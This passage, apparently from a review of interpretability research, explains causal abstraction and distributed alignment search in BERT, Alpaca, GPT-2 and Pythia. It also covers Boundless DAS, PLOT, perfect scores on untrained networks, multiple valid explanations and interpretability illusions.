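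Despite the score of 50%, the first layer of the equality network retains information about the objects. When Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through their version of the network, no two produced the same activations, so in principle the activations still identify the input. However, the network had moved inputs with the same two relations close together. In layer 1, the smallest distance between two such inputs was about a twentieth of the smallest distance between inputs whose relations differed, compared with about half for the raw inputs. The swaps provide no evidence that later layers use the remaining information about the objects to compare w with x.

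The BERT result depends on which pairs of base and source inputs the researchers used. Suppose the base words are "mammal" and "animal" and the source words are "poodle" and "dog". The first word entails the second in both inputs, so copying the relation would not change the answer. Copying only the word "dog" would change it, because BERT would then compare "mammal" with "dog", and not every mammal is a dog. A pair like this shows whether the copied part of the network carries a word or the relation. But if the source's relation is the same as the one the copied word would produce, a part that carries only the relation also passes the test. Geiger and colleagues describe how they chose the source words, but they don't report how many pairs could distinguish the two possibilities.

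Even with ideal pairs, "word identity" may be too specific a description of what a part of the network encodes. Every pair in the dataset contains a more general word and a more specific one, so a part that encoded only how general a word is might also pass the test.

If the researchers' reading is right, the two perfect scores come from networks at different stages of a comparison. The equality network has finished comparing by the end of layer 1 and passes on the result. At layer 9, BERT still has the two words and has not yet compared them. Someone who wanted to monitor the relation could read it almost directly from the subspace in the equality network, but in BERT they would also need to know how the later layers compare the words.

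Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone would not have shown whether the network represented a concept as a whole or only its parts. The researchers found the difference only because they had a specific idea of what the parts might be and wrote a high-level model for it. For equality and entailment, the obvious candidates are the two things being compared, but for many other concepts the parts are much less clear.

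## Price comparison in a seven-billion-parameter language model

Researchers had trained the equality networks and fine-tuned BERT for the tasks they then tested. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on Alpaca, using the model as released. Alpaca is a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters, which a Stanford group made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. To test a network of this size, Wu and colleagues first had to reduce the computation the search required.

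### Too many places to search

An experimenter must choose a layer, a token and a subspace size before running DAS. Alpaca has 32 layers, its activation vectors have 4,096 numbers each, and the prompts in the study were about 80 tokens long. That gives roughly 2,560 locations with 4,096 possible sizes at each, or more than ten million searches for a single variable. The experimenter can skip most of the sizes but may then miss the one that works.

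Geiger and colleagues' 2021 search of BERT took about a week of computing, even though they had no sizes to choose. They ran 154 experiments, which took an average of 1.15 hours each.

Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the subspace size along with the rotation. The obstacle is that a size is a whole number, while gradient descent can only adjust quantities that vary smoothly. Boundless DAS therefore gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, which sets how much of its value comes from the source input. For coordinate i and variable j, the weight is

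$$(M_j)_i = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right) \times \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ are the boundaries of the variable's subspace. The first factor is close to 1 for coordinates well above the lower boundary and the second for those well below the upper one, so the product is close to 1 only between them. With a single variable, the activation that goes back into the network is

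$$h' = R^{-1}\left((1 - M) \circ R\,h(b) + M \circ R\,h(s)\right)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

The temperature β controls how sharp the boundaries are. Wu and colleagues lowered it from 50 to 0.1 during training. If the boundaries are at 0 and 400, for example, the weights change like this:

| Coordinate | β = 50 | β = 10 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
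| 380 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 420 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Early in training, coordinate 420 takes 40% of its value from the source. The loss depends on that share, so gradient descent can move the boundary outwards or inwards to lower the loss. By the end of training, nearly every weight is 0 or 1, and the researchers round them all before computing the final IIA. The selected coordinates are always adjacent, but this doesn't limit which directions can be selected, because the rotation can put any direction at any position.

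Wu and colleagues say that a full DAS search over n coordinates and m variables takes O(n × m) computation, which grows in proportion to both, while Boundless DAS takes O(m). In Alpaca, this reduces the computation at each location by a factor of 4,096. Boundless DAS still requires a search over locations, although the paper presents it as replacing the brute-force steps that remained in DAS. Wu and colleagues trained a separate rotation for each layer and token they tested, limiting the search to seven of the 32 layers and to tokens from the price onwards. Each search took about an hour and a half on one A100, a data-center GPU, and the whole study took about two weeks on 16 of them.

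### Four ways to check a price

The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes if an item costs between two amounts and no otherwise, then gives the item's price. All amounts are between $0.00 and $9.99. The two bounds are $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger. With gaps in this range, Alpaca answers 85% of the prompts correctly.

The researchers used such a simple task because they struggled to find a better one. They tried maths, logic, coding and other problems on several public models, which mostly did badly on anything that needed an intermediate step.

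Wu and colleagues wrote four high-level models that each solve the task perfectly. One of their example counterfactual pairs shows how swaps can distinguish the models. The base has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50. The source has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The answer to both is "no", since the base price is too low and the source price is too high.

Suppose the variable is whether the price is above the lower bound. It is true in the source, because 9.50 is more than 3.50. After a swap, it is also true for the base in the high-level model. The base's price of 1.50 is below the upper bound of 7.50, so the answer becomes "yes".

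The other variables give a different result. If the swap transfers both of the source's bounds, the model checks whether 1.50 lies between 3.50 and 8.50 and answers "no". If it transfers only the mid-point of the source's bounds, 6.00, the answer is again "no", because 1.50 is 4.50 away from the mid-point and half the distance between the base's bounds is only 2.50. A location that carried the price would also produce "no", because 9.50 is outside the base's bounds.

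The table gives the prediction for this pair, the approximate IIA with a random rotation in place of the learned one, and the highest IIA Wu and colleagues found at any location.

| High-level model | What the variable holds | Prediction | Random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | yes | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus a second variable for whether the price is below the upper bound | yes, if the first variable is swapped | 0.50 | 0.86 |
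| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two bounds | no | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds | no | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Alpaca's mistakes limit these scores, so an IIA near 0.85 is about as good as the researchers could expect. The left-boundary model scores slightly higher, which can happen when a swap makes the network answer more reliably. The mid-point and bracket models score only 0.10 to 0.12 above a random rotation.

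Scores are high one or two tokens after the price, where Alpaca has made both comparisons by about layer 10. They drop over the next four tokens and are high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca copies the results to the last token before it answers. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5–10% of the space, or about 200 to 400 directions. The boundaries usually narrowed until no directions remained between them when the search failed.

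Wu and colleagues call the mid-point and bracket models inaccurate, but they searched only from the first digit of the price onward. The bounds come earlier in the prompt, and Alpaca has to process them there. A low score for bracket identity is therefore evidence against a single later token passing both bounds on to the output, but it doesn't show that the earlier tokens lack information about the bounds.

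### New prompts and wrong answers

A subspace that works only on prompts like those used to find it could be a product of the search. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the learned rotation fixed and changed the prompts. The last column of the table gives the correlation, across layers and tokens, between IIA in the new test and IIA in the original test.

| Test | Task accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation |
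|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, used to train the rotation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Bounds of 2.51 and 5.51, new | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the start | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Answers "True" and "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The first two rows use the left-boundary model, and the others use both boundaries. A price of 4.00 is below the lower bound used in training but above the new one, so a subspace that only separated prices above and below 5.49 would have failed on it. The result suggests that the subspace holds the outcome of comparing the price with whatever bound the prompt gives.

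The added sentences, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights", move the price to a different position in the prompt, and the alignment still held. When the answers were "True" and "False", it held almost everywhere except at the last token in the top three layers. Excluding those locations raised the correlation to 0.92. Alpaca has probably begun to encode the particular answer word by those layers.

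The score of 0.71 on inputs that Alpaca gets wrong is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues contrast it with a task accuracy of zero and suggest that Alpaca may use the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly miss the right output. But the task has only two answers, so arbitrary answers would also match many of the predictions, and 0.71 is the best result from many locations. The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence for their reading because it shows that the swaps worked in much the same places as before.

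### A random rotation and an untrained network

Wu and colleagues added two controls after reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated. In the first, they kept the size of the learned subspace but replaced the learned rotation with a random one. At layer 10, just after the price, the IIA for the two-boundary model fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The result therefore depends on which directions the search finds, since swapping an arbitrary few hundred has little effect.

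This control does not rule out that the search could have found suitable directions in any network, since the rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. For the second control, the researchers ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token. Even the highest score was hardly better than the 66% expected from always giving the more common answer.

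The search still found some subspaces that could push the untrained network's output towards "yes" or "no", though not towards the correct answer. It could also find subspaces that produced "dog" and "give" instead. When Wu and colleagues repeated the prompt changes on the untrained network, the IIA fell to 0% in every case. It also fell to 0% when they transferred the rotation to a LLaMA-7B with different random weights.

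They conclude that changing the prompt can expose accidental structure like this, which also appeared in very wide random layers in the equality experiment. Later work on untrained networks makes the problem look more serious, but the Alpaca result is supported by more than a high score, because its alignment also carried over to new bounds, added text and other answer words.

### When the search finds nothing

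Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 100% for a high-level model would identify a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only correct one. They also note that a low score doesn't show that the structure is absent. As with the smaller networks, the network may encode the variable non-linearly, or the right high-level model may not have been tested.

Alpaca's scores are below 100%, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Part of the shortfall arises because the high-level models always give the right answer, whereas Alpaca gives the wrong one 15% of the time. A high-level model that predicted those errors could in principle reach 100%, but Wu and colleagues leave building one to future work. A possible starting point is *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which used DAS to test whether language models compare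 quantities using separate cues for the number and the unit. Both cues influenced the models' decisions. Rules of thumb like these can fail on some inputs, so a high-level model built from them would predict some mistakes.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic, in two versions of a language model from different stages of its training. On new problems, the best swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Producing an exact number is much harder than getting a yes or no right, but the swaps still clearly failed, even though each learned subspace took up just over half of the 4,096 directions. As with the low scores in BERT, the result leaves open whether the models use a carry variable.

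The learned size is also a poor guide to whether a search succeeded, since the boundaries stayed wide apart in this failed one. The size varies between successful searches too. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) applied Boundless DAS to the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The subspace for the name's position took up 15% of the dimensions, and the subspace for the name itself took up 47%.

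### Choosing the layer and token automatically

Many researchers still search layer by layer. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained a separate intervention at every layer and every position in its sentence templates, and fixed the size of each at one dimension instead of searching for it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learned the size with sharpening masks.

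HyperDAS, from Sun and colleagues, automates more of the search by using a second neural network to select the tokens where a concept is represented and construct the subspace for it. On Llama3-8B, it achieved the best results up to then on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating the different attributes of an entity within a network's activations. This flexibility increases the risk that the second network adds information that was absent from the network under study. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the risk and made several design choices to reduce it.

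PLOT, which Chang and colleagues first released in May 2026, finds promising locations before training any rotation. It swaps each high-level variable across a set of input pairs and records how the high-level model's output changes. It does the same for each candidate location in the network. A variable and a location with similar effects are likely to correspond, so PLOT matches the two sets of records.

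PLOT does this with optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another with the lowest total penalty. Here the penalty for matching a variable with a location is the squared distance between their records. The method produces a table of weights that links every variable to every location. PLOT first uses these weights to choose a layer, then repeats the procedure on smaller parts of that layer. The researcher can swap the selected parts directly or run DAS in the selected layer.

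Chang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, with questions such as "A banana is yellow. What color is a banana?" and four lettered answers. One high-level variable is the position of the right answer in the list, and the other is its letter. A full DAS search at the last token covers 26 layers and ten subspace sizes for each variable, or 520 rotations. Once PLOT has chosen a layer for each variable, only 20 remain. These are the results in the October 2026 revision of the paper:

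| Method | IIA | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Full DAS | 0.896 | 510 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 0.875 | 25 |
| PLOT alone | 0.861 | 68 |
| Masking baseline, which selects parts of the activation to swap | 0.857 | 15 |

PLOT made DAS about 20 times faster but lowered its score by two percentage points. In the first version of the paper, both methods scored 0.931. The revised test uses only pairs for which the swap should change the variable, so a location that has no effect gets no credit.

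Much of the benefit seems to come from searching in stages. When PLOT searched groups of neurons from all the layers at once, its IIA was 0.60, compared with 0.83 when it chose the layer first. The matching method matters less. In one comparison, optimal transport scored 0.862 in 41 minutes, and ranking locations by their IIA scored 0.853 in 24 minutes. But the version of optimal transport can matter a lot. The standard version must give every layer some weight, and in all five runs it chose layer 6 for the answer's position, where no swap worked. A version that can leave layers unmatched chose layer 17 or 19, where 69–78% of swaps worked.

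### The largest networks tested

PLOT has made the search faster on a network smaller than Alpaca, and Chang and colleagues say that larger networks will need further engineering. The largest networks in published tests of this kind appear to have about 70 billion parameters. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) swapped residual stream vectors in models up to Llama 2 70B on tasks that require finding information in a text. The high-level model has one variable for what the prompt asks for and another for the text to search. The IIA was above 85% in 91 of 106 combinations of model and task, not counting swaps of the second variable. Later work on how models link entities used a model with 72 billion parameters.

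Swapping a whole vector requires no training, so such tests take much less compute than DAS. The main obstacle for DAS is the size of the rotation, which grows with the square of the vector's width. Wu and colleagues estimated that Boundless DAS could handle Bloom-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters and vectors of 14,336 numbers. The rotation would have about 205 million parameters and could be trained on a single GPU, with the model itself spread over others. This works for only one token at a time because a rotation that covers several tokens becomes too large, as in BERT.

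All of these tests require reading and overwriting activations during a run, and DAS also requires gradients from the output back to the swapped activation. A service that only accepts and returns text allows neither, so outside researchers mostly work with models whose developers have published the weights. Researchers without the hardware to run these models can use projects such as *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which provide shared access to the internals of open-weight models. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the tests or give someone else the same access.

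## Perfect scores from untrained networks

The searches in BERT, Alpaca and the equality networks all swapped either whole neurons or linear subspaces, a restriction that the definition of causal abstraction does not require. Sutter and colleagues removed it and found that, with a flexible enough alignment map, even a language model with random weights can appear to follow an algorithm perfectly.

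### Three hypotheses about how networks store information

An alignment map only finds variables that the network stores in a form the map can separate. Choosing a type of map therefore means making an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three such assumptions:

| Hypothesis | Where the network can store a variable | Permitted alignment maps |
|---|---|---|
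| Privileged bases | In its own group of neurons | The identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are |
| Linear representation | In a linear subspace | Linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS |
| Non-linear representation | In any pattern of activations | Any invertible function |

Each hypothesis includes the one above it as a special case. The 2021 search of BERT relied on the first, and DAS relies on the second, the linear representation hypothesis.

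Networks plausibly store variables linearly, because each layer first multiplies its input by a table of weights, so later layers can easily read a variable that lies along fixed directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists studies that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, syntax and other tasks. But those studies looked only for linear variables, so they can't show how many nonlinear ones they missed.

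Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols are known exceptions. They encode each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. If a symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

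The two groups also disagree about what counts as non-linear. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this finding as evidence against the linear hypothesis, while Geiger and colleagues cite it as an example of linear features that span more than one dimension. A circle lies in a plane, so DAS could in principle change the represented day by swapping the values in a two-dimensional subspace.

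### Why an unrestricted map always works

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. As in the experiments, the proof covers only interventions with values that some input produces. It makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of texts and digital images.
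- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. The researchers prove that transformers with random weights almost surely have this property, if we ignore rounding.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

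We can illustrate the proof with the network that adds three digits. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (2, 4, 7), and suppose we want to show that a layer computes S = x + y, regardless of what it actually computes.

The map first gives every activation new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the input. This is always possible because there are only 1,000 inputs and infinitely many real numbers. One coordinate stands for S, and a swap combines the source's value for that coordinate with the base's values for the others.

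No input produces this combination, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't limit where the map can send it. The combination identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the high-level model's prediction, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, so the map can send it to any unused activation that makes the later layers output 9. There are always enough of these, because a small change to an activation usually leaves the output the same.

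A second map can do this for a rival model whose variable is y + z. It sends the same combination to an activation that leads to 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. This counterfactual pair would normally distinguish the two models, but with these maps both score 100% on the same network, because each map works as a lookup table that already contains the answers.

A rotation doesn't have this freedom, because its effect on all activations is fixed once we know what it does to as many linearly independent activations as the layer has neurons. The theorem therefore does not apply to DAS with linear maps.

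### Equality networks with random weights

The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible residual network, or RevNet, as the alignment map. Each RevNet layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting the same terms in reverse order recovers a and b exactly, so the map is invertible however complicated F and G are. The researchers could make it more flexible by adding layers or widening F and G.

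With a ten-layer RevNet, the scores for the equality relations were close to perfect in every layer of the tested network. The drop in scores with rotations in later layers therefore shows only where the network stops storing the information in linear form, not where the information disappears.

Sutter and colleagues then applied the method to equality networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most flexible map still reached over 80% IIA in the first layer for the model with both relations, compared with about 50% by chance. Tests on small random networks had been a reassuring control for rotations, but they are not reassuring for a RevNet.

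One high-level model, whose variable holds the first object, scored near 50% with every type of map, even the RevNet, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their RevNet was too small to represent that map. When they trained it on 1.28 million examples, it scored no higher than 55% even on those examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, it scored above 99% on them, probably by memorising them.

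The test did reject a false model in this case, but only because the map had limited capacity. A larger RevNet might accept it.

### Identifying who receives the object

The second task, indirect object identification, is a standard test case for interpretability research on language models. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana", the recipient of the object and the only name that has appeared just once.

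The high-level model has one variable for the order of the names. If A is the first name and B the second, the prompt above has the order ABBA, because Kristi gives the mango to Juana. If Juana were the giver, the order would be ABAB. The high-level model outputs A for ABBA and B for ABAB. Copying the variable from an ABAB source into the prompt above should therefore change the answer to "Kristi", even though Kristi is the giver in that prompt.

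Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout training. They used four models with between 31 and 410 million parameters and swapped activations in the middle layer. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task during training. None of the four can do it with random weights, yet the RevNet reached an IIA of 100% on all of them in that state.

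The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task. The fifth assumption is necessary because swapping an input with itself restores the original activation, so the network gives its own answer. When the swap is between different inputs, the map can produce a different answer, which is probably why the map can succeed on a network that always gets the task wrong.

After full training, the two smaller models scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that activations in such small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information it needs. Whatever the cause, the score can't be measuring what these models learned, because it was highest before training.

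The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training. Its scores at different stages depended on how complex the map was:

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| RevNet with eight layers | Near-perfect from the start |
| RevNet with four layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with one or two layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
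| Linear map | Follows the model's accuracy and comes close to perfect only at the end |

Simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task, so the complexity a map needs is more informative here than the best score. We learn almost nothing about the language model if an eight-layer RevNet succeeds from the start, but a linear map that succeeds only once the model can do the task is much better evidence that the causal model describes its computation.

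Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours the linear hypothesis, but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself.

This leaves researchers with what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, every algorithm passes. They have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow between these extremes.

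Researchers who train probes had the same problem, because a complex probe can learn to compute the variable instead of reading it from the network. They tried comparing each probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, or measuring how accuracy rises with the probe's complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the question.

### Whether generalisation solves the problem

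The map in the proof memorises the answer to every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues stress that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs if they did. When they trained the RevNet on some names and tested it on others, the IIA was low. Testing on names that were not used in training can therefore catch at least some false alignments.

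New test inputs are not always enough, though. The test objects in the equality task were new random vectors, and the RevNet still scored over 80% on untrained networks. It had probably learned to compare objects itself, which would also work on objects it had never seen.

A stronger test changes the task in a way that the network should handle but that the map was not trained on. Rewording the price-comparison prompts was one such test, and the alignments found in the untrained LLaMA-7B failed it.

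### The defence of causal abstraction

Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction, accepts Sutter and colleagues' theorem in a paper with Harding and Icard. They place it in a long philosophical debate about what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. In the 1980s and 1990s, Putnam and Searle argued that if carrying out a computation only requires some mapping between physical and computational states, then almost any object carries out almost any computation. Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument because it matches any algorithm to any suitable network even when the mapping must preserve those causal relations.

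Geiger and colleagues respond that a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain its behaviour well. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm if a map, however strange, lets an experimenter produce every effect that the algorithm predicts.

They illustrate the difference with a circuit that solves the equality task by computing the final answer from all four inputs in one step. A separate component checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses its result. The circuit never separately checks whether the second pair matches.

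Even so, we can work out from the circuit's state whether the second pair matches. The final answer is "true" exactly when the two pairs have the same relation, so if it is "true" and the first pair matches, the second must match too. By redefining the variables, we can describe the circuit as making two comparisons and combining them. But to change one of these comparisons, an experimenter may have to rewrite the rule for another component instead of just overwriting a value. Most people would say that the circuit doesn't really work as described, and Geiger and colleagues attribute this intuition to our standards for good explanations.

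For them, a good explanation should predict what a system will do in untested cases, including after further training. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If she really does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, she should manage the same task with arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. An algorithm that fits only because of a contrived map gives no reason to expect success on the new task.

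They also cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models handle altered tasks, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of dollars. They expect some systems to need more complicated maps, but this research supports using linear ones.

They overstate their case when they reply that reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem proves. RevNets failed to learn them for the first object and for unfamiliar names, but did learn near-perfect maps for the equality relations and for indirect object identification. The difficulty of learning such maps is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

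The defence supports a narrower claim than the one the theorem challenges. A high IIA can support an explanation, but only if the map is simple and the alignment predicts behaviour on new versions of the task. Geiger and colleagues do not offer a general rule for choosing the map, and say that the right restriction may depend on the system and the task. Anyone who looks for a concept without knowing how the network stores it still faces the dilemma.

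### Many explanations for one network

Another problem is that, even with the strictest maps, several explanations can fit the same network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations and test each one.

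Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks for "x but not y" and for "y but not x". Both algorithms always give the right answer, but only the first has a variable for "both inputs are true".

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by assigning their variables to groups of neurons and making interchange interventions. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

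They also worked in the other direction, starting with circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task without the rest. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700 and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment.

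Some of these multiple explanations are harmless. A network may carry the same variable through several layers, as Alpaca appears to do with the results of its comparisons, in which case swaps should succeed in more than one place. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so few counterfactual pairs could rule out a wrong algorithm. Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks may narrow the choice. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show that it does.

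They also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, if an explanation only has to predict and control a network, several can be equally good. That is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a network represents a particular concept. In the XOR example, the tests could support two algorithms, only one of which contains the concept "both inputs are true".

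Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements, such as accounting for every part of the network, including those outside the explanation.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without trying to identify it. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. It then checks whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if the two kinds of resemblance are indistinguishable, and 0 if a network always resembles its own variants more.

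The researchers tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and made 100 variants of each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one duplicate-counting algorithm averaged only 0.01.

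Sun and Toneva also applied the method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The activations therefore contain evidence about the algorithm beyond what correct answers provide.

The method can't determine which of several algorithms correctly describes a network. It also measures resemblance with linear maps, so it relies on much the same assumption as DAS. Its main practical use may be to show that a large model works like a smaller one, which researchers could then study in more detail.

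## Interventions that produce the effect they are meant to detect

A linear alignment map cannot work as a lookup table, but a linear swap can still give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along one direction can change the output by sending information through a pathway the network does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

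### A swap that opens an unused pathway

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is

$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

In normal use, only $h_3$ affects the output. The unit $h_1$ also holds x, but its output weight is zero. The unit $h_2$ has an output weight of 2, but its value is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

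Now suppose we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$. If the source input is x′, the hidden layer becomes

$$(x, 0, x) + \frac{x' - x}{2}(1, 1, 0) = \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right)$$

and the output is $2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$. The table compares this with other swaps for a base of 1 and a source of 5.

| What we swap | Hidden layer after the swap | Output |
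|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The hypothesis that the direction (1, 1, 0) holds x gets an IIA of 100%, even though swapping both $h_1$ and $h_2$ doesn't change the output. The two inputs differ in $h_1$ but not in $h_2$, and a swap along this direction changes both units by the same amount. The swap therefore adds half of the difference to $h_2$, and the weight of 2 on $h_2$ doubles it to the full difference.

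Erasing the direction doesn't expose the problem either. If we remove the activation's component along (1, 1, 0), the hidden layer becomes (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output is zero for every input, as it would be if the network had lost its only copy of x.

### The order of names in GPT-2

DAS looks for any direction that produces the predicted outputs, so it could find a combination like this in a language model. One likely place is an MLP, the small feed-forward network in each transformer layer that processes every token separately. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden layer can therefore vary without affecting the MLP's output.

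Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, and heads in later layers that use that position to determine which name to copy. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in this MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped the values along each direction between prompts that differed only in this order, so every successful swap should make GPT-2 output the wrong name. The table gives the share of answers that changed and the average fall in the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A fall above 100% means that, on average, GPT-2 gives the wrong name a higher probability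 than the right one.

| What they swapped | Fall in log-odds (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: only the part of it that the output weights read | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

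Swapping only the activation along the MLP direction nearly halves GPT-2's log-odds for the right name, but swapping the whole hidden layer slightly raises them. Most of the effect also disappears when the swap leaves out the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects, as we would expect if GPT-2 uses that direction.

Larger subspaces gave the same pattern. Intervening on a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the log-odds by 62%. When the researchers split each of its directions into the part that affects the MLP's output and the part that doesn't, and swapped all the parts independently, the log-odds fell by only 17%. Splitting the directions this way made little difference in the residual stream.

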